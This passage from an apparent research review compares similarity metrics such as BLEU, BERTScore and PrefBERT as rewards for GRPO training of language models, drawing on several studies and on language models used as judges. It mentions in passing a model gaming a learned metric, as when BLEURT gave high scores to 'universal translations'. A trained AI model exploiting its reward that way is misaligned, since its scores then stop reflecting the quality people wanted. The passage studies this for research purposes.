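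The BLEU reward did better on factual accuracy. An automatic checker split the 7B models' answers into claims and searched the web for support for each one. On one set of questions, its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 89.0 for the model trained with BLEU, 87.0 for the one trained with the reward model, and 81.6 for the one given one pass of supervised training. On a set of history questions, the scores were 54.2, 50.5 and 51.4, in the same order. On a third set, BLEU and the reward model tied at about 60.6, while supervised training scored 45.0. The checker does not test whether an answer addresses the question.

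BERTScore worked as well as BLEU in the same setting. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on the 1,000 hardest prompts, with five references for each, and the average benchmark score was 44.2 with either metric as the reward. This is the best result for BERTScore as a reward on general requests, but it comes from one run with one model, and no people judged the outputs.

The same experiments show that a score can agree with users on existing texts and still be a poor predictor of training results. The average of BLEU and a reward model agreed with users more often than BLEU alone, but the model trained on it scored 43.9, compared with 45.3 for the model trained on BLEU alone with the same references. BLEU with Gemini's references agreed with users more often than the length rule did, but training on those references left the model at 34.6, almost exactly its starting score. Length may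 again be the reason, since Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and training cut the model's outputs off at 512, so the model often could not match them.

In the only comparison judged by people, two of the paper's authors rated answers to 120 prompts from the BLEU-trained 7B model and the one trained with the reward model, without knowing which model had written which answer. One author found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good for 67.5 percent of the prompts, and the other author did for 52.5 percent.

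"At least as good" counts every tie in favour of the BLEU-trained model. The two annotators preferred the other model's answer outright in 96 of their 240 judgments. Both had a clear preference in only 63 of the 120 cases, so at least 57 judgments were ties, which leaves the BLEU-trained model with at most 87 outright wins. This still supports the paper's conclusion that the two models were about equally good. These judgments don't show whether people preferred either model to the starting model or to the supervised one.

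### When training on BERTScore made answers worse

A month later, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, which Chang also co-wrote, reported a much worse result for BERTScore. It proposed PrefBERT, a network with 150 million parameters, trained on 19,000 rated answers, that takes an answer and the reference and predicts how people would rate the answer from 1 to 5.

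The researchers trained two models with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts, using four graded rewards in separate runs: BERTScore, ROUGE-L, PrefBERT, and a three-billion-parameter reward model that doesn't use a reference. They also tried supervised training on the references. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated a sample from the larger model without knowing which version had written what. The table shows how many answers received a 4 or a 5:

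| Training | 1.5B model, rated by GPT-4 | 3B model, rated by GPT-4 | 3B model, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.87% | 53.22% | 37.80% |
| BERTScore | 6.50% | 47.89% | 41.46% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.79% | 40.74% | 41.66% |
| PrefBERT | 65.37% | 70.70% | 51.0% |
| Reward model | 65.73% | 71.55% | 31.7% |
| Supervised | 14.64% | 14.14% | 13.41% |

GPT-4 rated the smaller model's answers far worse after training on BERTScore, and the larger model's slightly worse. The 3B model's reward rose by 0.25 during training, so its answers became more similar to the references while GPT-4's ratings of them fell.

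People who rated the 3B model put the BERTScore version slightly ahead of the untrained one, at 41.46 percent to 37.80. The paper describes a sample of 150 prompts, but most of the overall percentages are exact fractions of 82, which suggests 82 ratings per model and a difference of only three ratings between these two. PrefBERT's overall percentage is lower than its percentage on each of the three datasets (60, 55 and 55), which is impossible for an average, so its true lead may be larger.

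People and GPT-4 disagreed most about the 3B model trained with the reward model, which wrote 710 words per answer, compared with 194 for the untrained model. GPT-4 rated these long answers highest, whereas people rated them below the untrained model's. The BERTScore version wrote 180 words per answer, close to the references' average of 185, so a preference for length might explain part of its small decline in GPT-4's ratings. That preference is less likely to explain the collapse of the 1.5B model, which people did not rate.

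### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Chang and colleagues | PrefBERT study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Base models, one after brief supervised training | Models already trained to follow instructions |
| References | Answers from people and from models such as ChatGPT | Reddit answers, web documents, and answers from an older OpenAI model |
| Prompts | The hardest 5,000 of 50,000 | About 29,500, not selected for difficulty |
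| Outputs per prompt | 8 | 4 |
| Supervised training on the references | Helped | Hurt |

The choice of metric is not the explanation, because BERTScore did as well as BLEU in the first study. Group size is probably not the explanation either, because GRPO training with the PrefBERT reward produced large gains with the same four outputs per prompt.

Chang and colleagues' 7B model improved clearly even with randomly selected training prompts, though hard prompts helped more. In a test with 1,000 prompts, its score rose from 34.3 before training to 40.7 with random prompts and 45.3 with the hardest, but fell to 33.4 with the easiest.

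The starting model probably accounts for more of the difference in results. A base model can learn a lot from almost any sensible reference. Before training, for example, the 7B model answered a request for newspaper headlines with a programming exercise. After training on BLEU, it wrote headlines, but its average score was still well below that of the developer's instruction-tuned version. The PrefBERT study started from instruction-tuned models of the same family, which already had the basic habits that the base model learned from BLEU training.

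Reference quality is the explanation that best fits the results. Supervised training on the references gives a rough idea of the effect of imitating them. In the first study, it raised the 7B model's score by 5.7 points in a single pass, but in the PrefBERT study it cut the 3B model's share of well-rated answers from 53 to 14 percent. The researchers blame the casual and sometimes wrong answers from Reddit, where the share fell from 66 to 2.5 percent. But it also fell from 64 to 37 percent on the prompts with answers from the older OpenAI model. The models apparently wrote better answers than their references before training, so a higher similarity score meant moving towards worse text.

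This remains an inference. Supervised training can damage a model in other ways, for instance by overwriting what it learned before, and the study does not report ratings of the references themselves. The 1.5B model also did worse after training on BERTScore (6.5 percent) than after imitating the references directly (14.6 percent), so the BERTScore reward must have done some harm beyond that caused by poor references.

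### Legal answers, exam explanations and reconstructed texts

In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) also started from instruction-tuned models, and a similarity reward helped the models. They trained three seven-billion-parameter models to answer questions about Thai law from retrieved legal texts. Part of the reward was for citing the right laws. The rest was either a graded score for the embedding similarity between the answer and a reference answer, or a 72-billion-parameter language model's rating of the answer's content.

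GPT-4o then judged how much of the reference answer's content each answer covered, and whether the answer was consistent with the reference, meaning that it did not contradict it. On questions about corporate and commercial law, like those in training, both scores ran from 0 to 1:

| Starting model | Measure | Before | Language model as reward | Similarity as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Coverage | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
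| Qwen2.5 | Consistency | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Typhoon2 | Coverage | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Typhoon2 | Consistency | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | Coverage | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | Consistency | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The similarity reward gave the best coverage for every model, but using the language model's verdicts as the reward always gave better consistency. Qwen2.5's answers contradicted the reference more often after training on similarity than before, as one would expect if the score is more sensitive to missing content than to wrong details.

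The gain in coverage came from the similarity reward. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues trained OpenThaiGPT1.5 on the citation rewards alone, its coverage stayed at 0.55. Training with the similarity reward also took less computing time, at 104 GPU hours per model compared with 264 when a language model gave the reward.

The benefit mostly disappeared on tax rulings, which the models had not trained on and which often require combining several laws. The average of citation accuracy, coverage and consistency rose from 0.336 to 0.356 for Typhoon2 and from 0.354 to 0.366 for OpenThaiGPT1.5, but fell from 0.373 to 0.346 for Qwen2.5. When the researchers compared similarity with answer quality directly, answers more similar to the reference tended to be better on commercial law, but similarity and quality were almost unrelated on tax rulings. Supervised training raised all three models' averages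 on commercial law and lowered all three on tax rulings.

One study does not fit that pattern. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to explain answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, using tutors' explanations as references. The reward was the sum of a graded similarity score, a point for the correct answer, a point for the required format, and some credit for showing the model's reasoning.

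Their similarity score has a useful correction. Explanations tend to have high embedding cosines with one another, so the researchers averaged the embeddings of random texts from the dataset and subtracted the output's similarity to this average:

$$r_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(v, v^*) - \cos(v, \bar v)\big]$$

Here v is the embedding of the output, v* is the embedding of the reference, and v̄ is the average embedding. Unlike BERTScore's baseline rescaling, this correction subtracts more when the output resembles explanations in general, so generic answers score lower.

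Three language models compared the resulting explanations in pairs, and Pappone and colleagues converted the verdicts to chess-style Elo ratings. The model trained with the similarity reward ranked first at 1554, compared with 1507 for the model trained with ROUGE-L as the reward and 1481 for the one trained with a language model's verdicts. The 47-point lead over the ROUGE-L model corresponds to winning about 57 percent of comparisons. In a separate comparison, all three models answered about 58 percent of questions correctly, so the similarity reward affected the explanations more than the answers. Supervised training on the tutors' explanations had slightly lowered the model's rating, from 1504 to 1485, but rewarding similarity to such explanations then raised it, so the effect of supervised training does not reliably predict whether a similarity reward will help.

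Even a perfect reference does not guarantee that the score tracks what matters. In the reconstruction experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the reference was the original text itself, yet preference training with BERTScore did not improve the results. They used a language model to answer questions from each reconstruction, and another round of the same model to grade the answers against the original:

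| Pairs chosen by | BERTScore | Gist recovered | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |

The small declines in the second row may be noise, since measured gains in a related setting varied by about 0.01 between random seeds. The last two rows are more informative, because BERTScore ranks these four models in almost exactly the wrong order. But the grader that measured gist and detail had also chosen the training pairs in those rows, which gave those models an advantage. No people judged any of the reconstructions.

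### Language models as judges, and metrics as reward models

Apart from the two small comparisons by authors, language models gave nearly all the verdicts on these trained models. Using several language models as judges, as Pappone and colleagues did, helps less than it seems to, because judges can agree by making the same mistakes. Gehrmann asked language models whether news summaries contained only information from the article. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict in 89 percent of cases, but the language models tested matched the human labels in 70 to 74 percent. Human raters agreed with one another in only 73 percent of cases.

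Gehrmann mainly argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, and that researchers on each side too rarely use the other's work. Some support comes from a test of CometKiwi, a metric with 550 million parameters that was then three years old, and GPT-4o. Each had to pick which of two translations people had rated higher when the ratings were close. CometKiwi was right more often than GPT-4o on translations from English into Chinese (86 to 80 percent) and German (68 to 61 percent). GPT-4o was clearly better on translations into English from German (71 to 59 percent) and Chinese (77 to 59 percent).

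On the summaries, a metric trained for that task had a correlation of 0.59 with human labels, while the language models had correlations between 0.42 and 0.50.

These results favour small metrics trained on human ratings, which BERTScore is not. PrefBERT's success is consistent with them. Like BERTScore, PrefBERT compares an answer with a reference, but it has learned which differences people care about. However, Gehrmann's tests used existing texts, and a metric trained on ratings can still fail once a model is trained to raise its scores, as happened when BLEURT gave high scores to universal translations.

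### What a threshold would change

All of these experiments used graded rewards, or preferences derived from graded scores, and a threshold could make the result better or worse. For a thresholded reward, the covariance between rating and reward is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(q, r) = p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar q_{\text{pass}} - \bar q_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

where p is the pass rate and the two averages are the ratings of passing and failing texts. Early training therefore improves the text only if people like the passing outputs better, on average, than the failing ones. Whether they do depends on τ.

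Suppose a model writes four kinds of answer equally often. Off-topic answers score 0.70 and people rate them 1 out of 5. Vague answers score 0.80 and rate 3, correct answers in the model's own words score 0.86 and rate 4, and close copies of the reference with a wrong date score 0.92 and rate 2. The graded score has a positive covariance with the ratings, so training on it helps at first. The table shows what happens with a threshold:

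| Threshold | Average rating, passing | Average rating, failing | Early effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Better text |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Better text |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 2.7 | Worse text |

BLEU's 74 percent agreement with users is also weaker evidence for a thresholded reward than for a graded one. The figure measures how well BLEU ranks two answers to the same prompt, and graded GRPO makes much the same comparison. A thresholded reward compares every answer with the same fixed number, whatever the prompt. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, about the world's population in 2000, the answer that the user preferred had a BLEU score of 0.18 and the other had 0.10. In another, about fraudulent financial advice, the preferred answer scored 0.087 and the other 0.027. BLEU ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates both, because it would have to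 be above 0.10 for the first pair and no higher than 0.087 for the second.

A threshold might help when the references are poor. A graded BERTScore reward keeps pulling the model towards the references, however bad they are. If nearly all of the model's answers already passed a lenient threshold, the answers within most groups would get identical rewards, and training would barely change the model. That might have kept the 1.5B model in the PrefBERT study from getting worse, but nobody has tested it.

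When the references are good, a threshold could remove much of the benefit of training on BLEU scores. Chang and colleagues' model learned most from the prompts on which its answers had the lowest scores. Its answers to those prompts would pass a fixed threshold least often, so many groups would contain only failing answers and give no learning signal.
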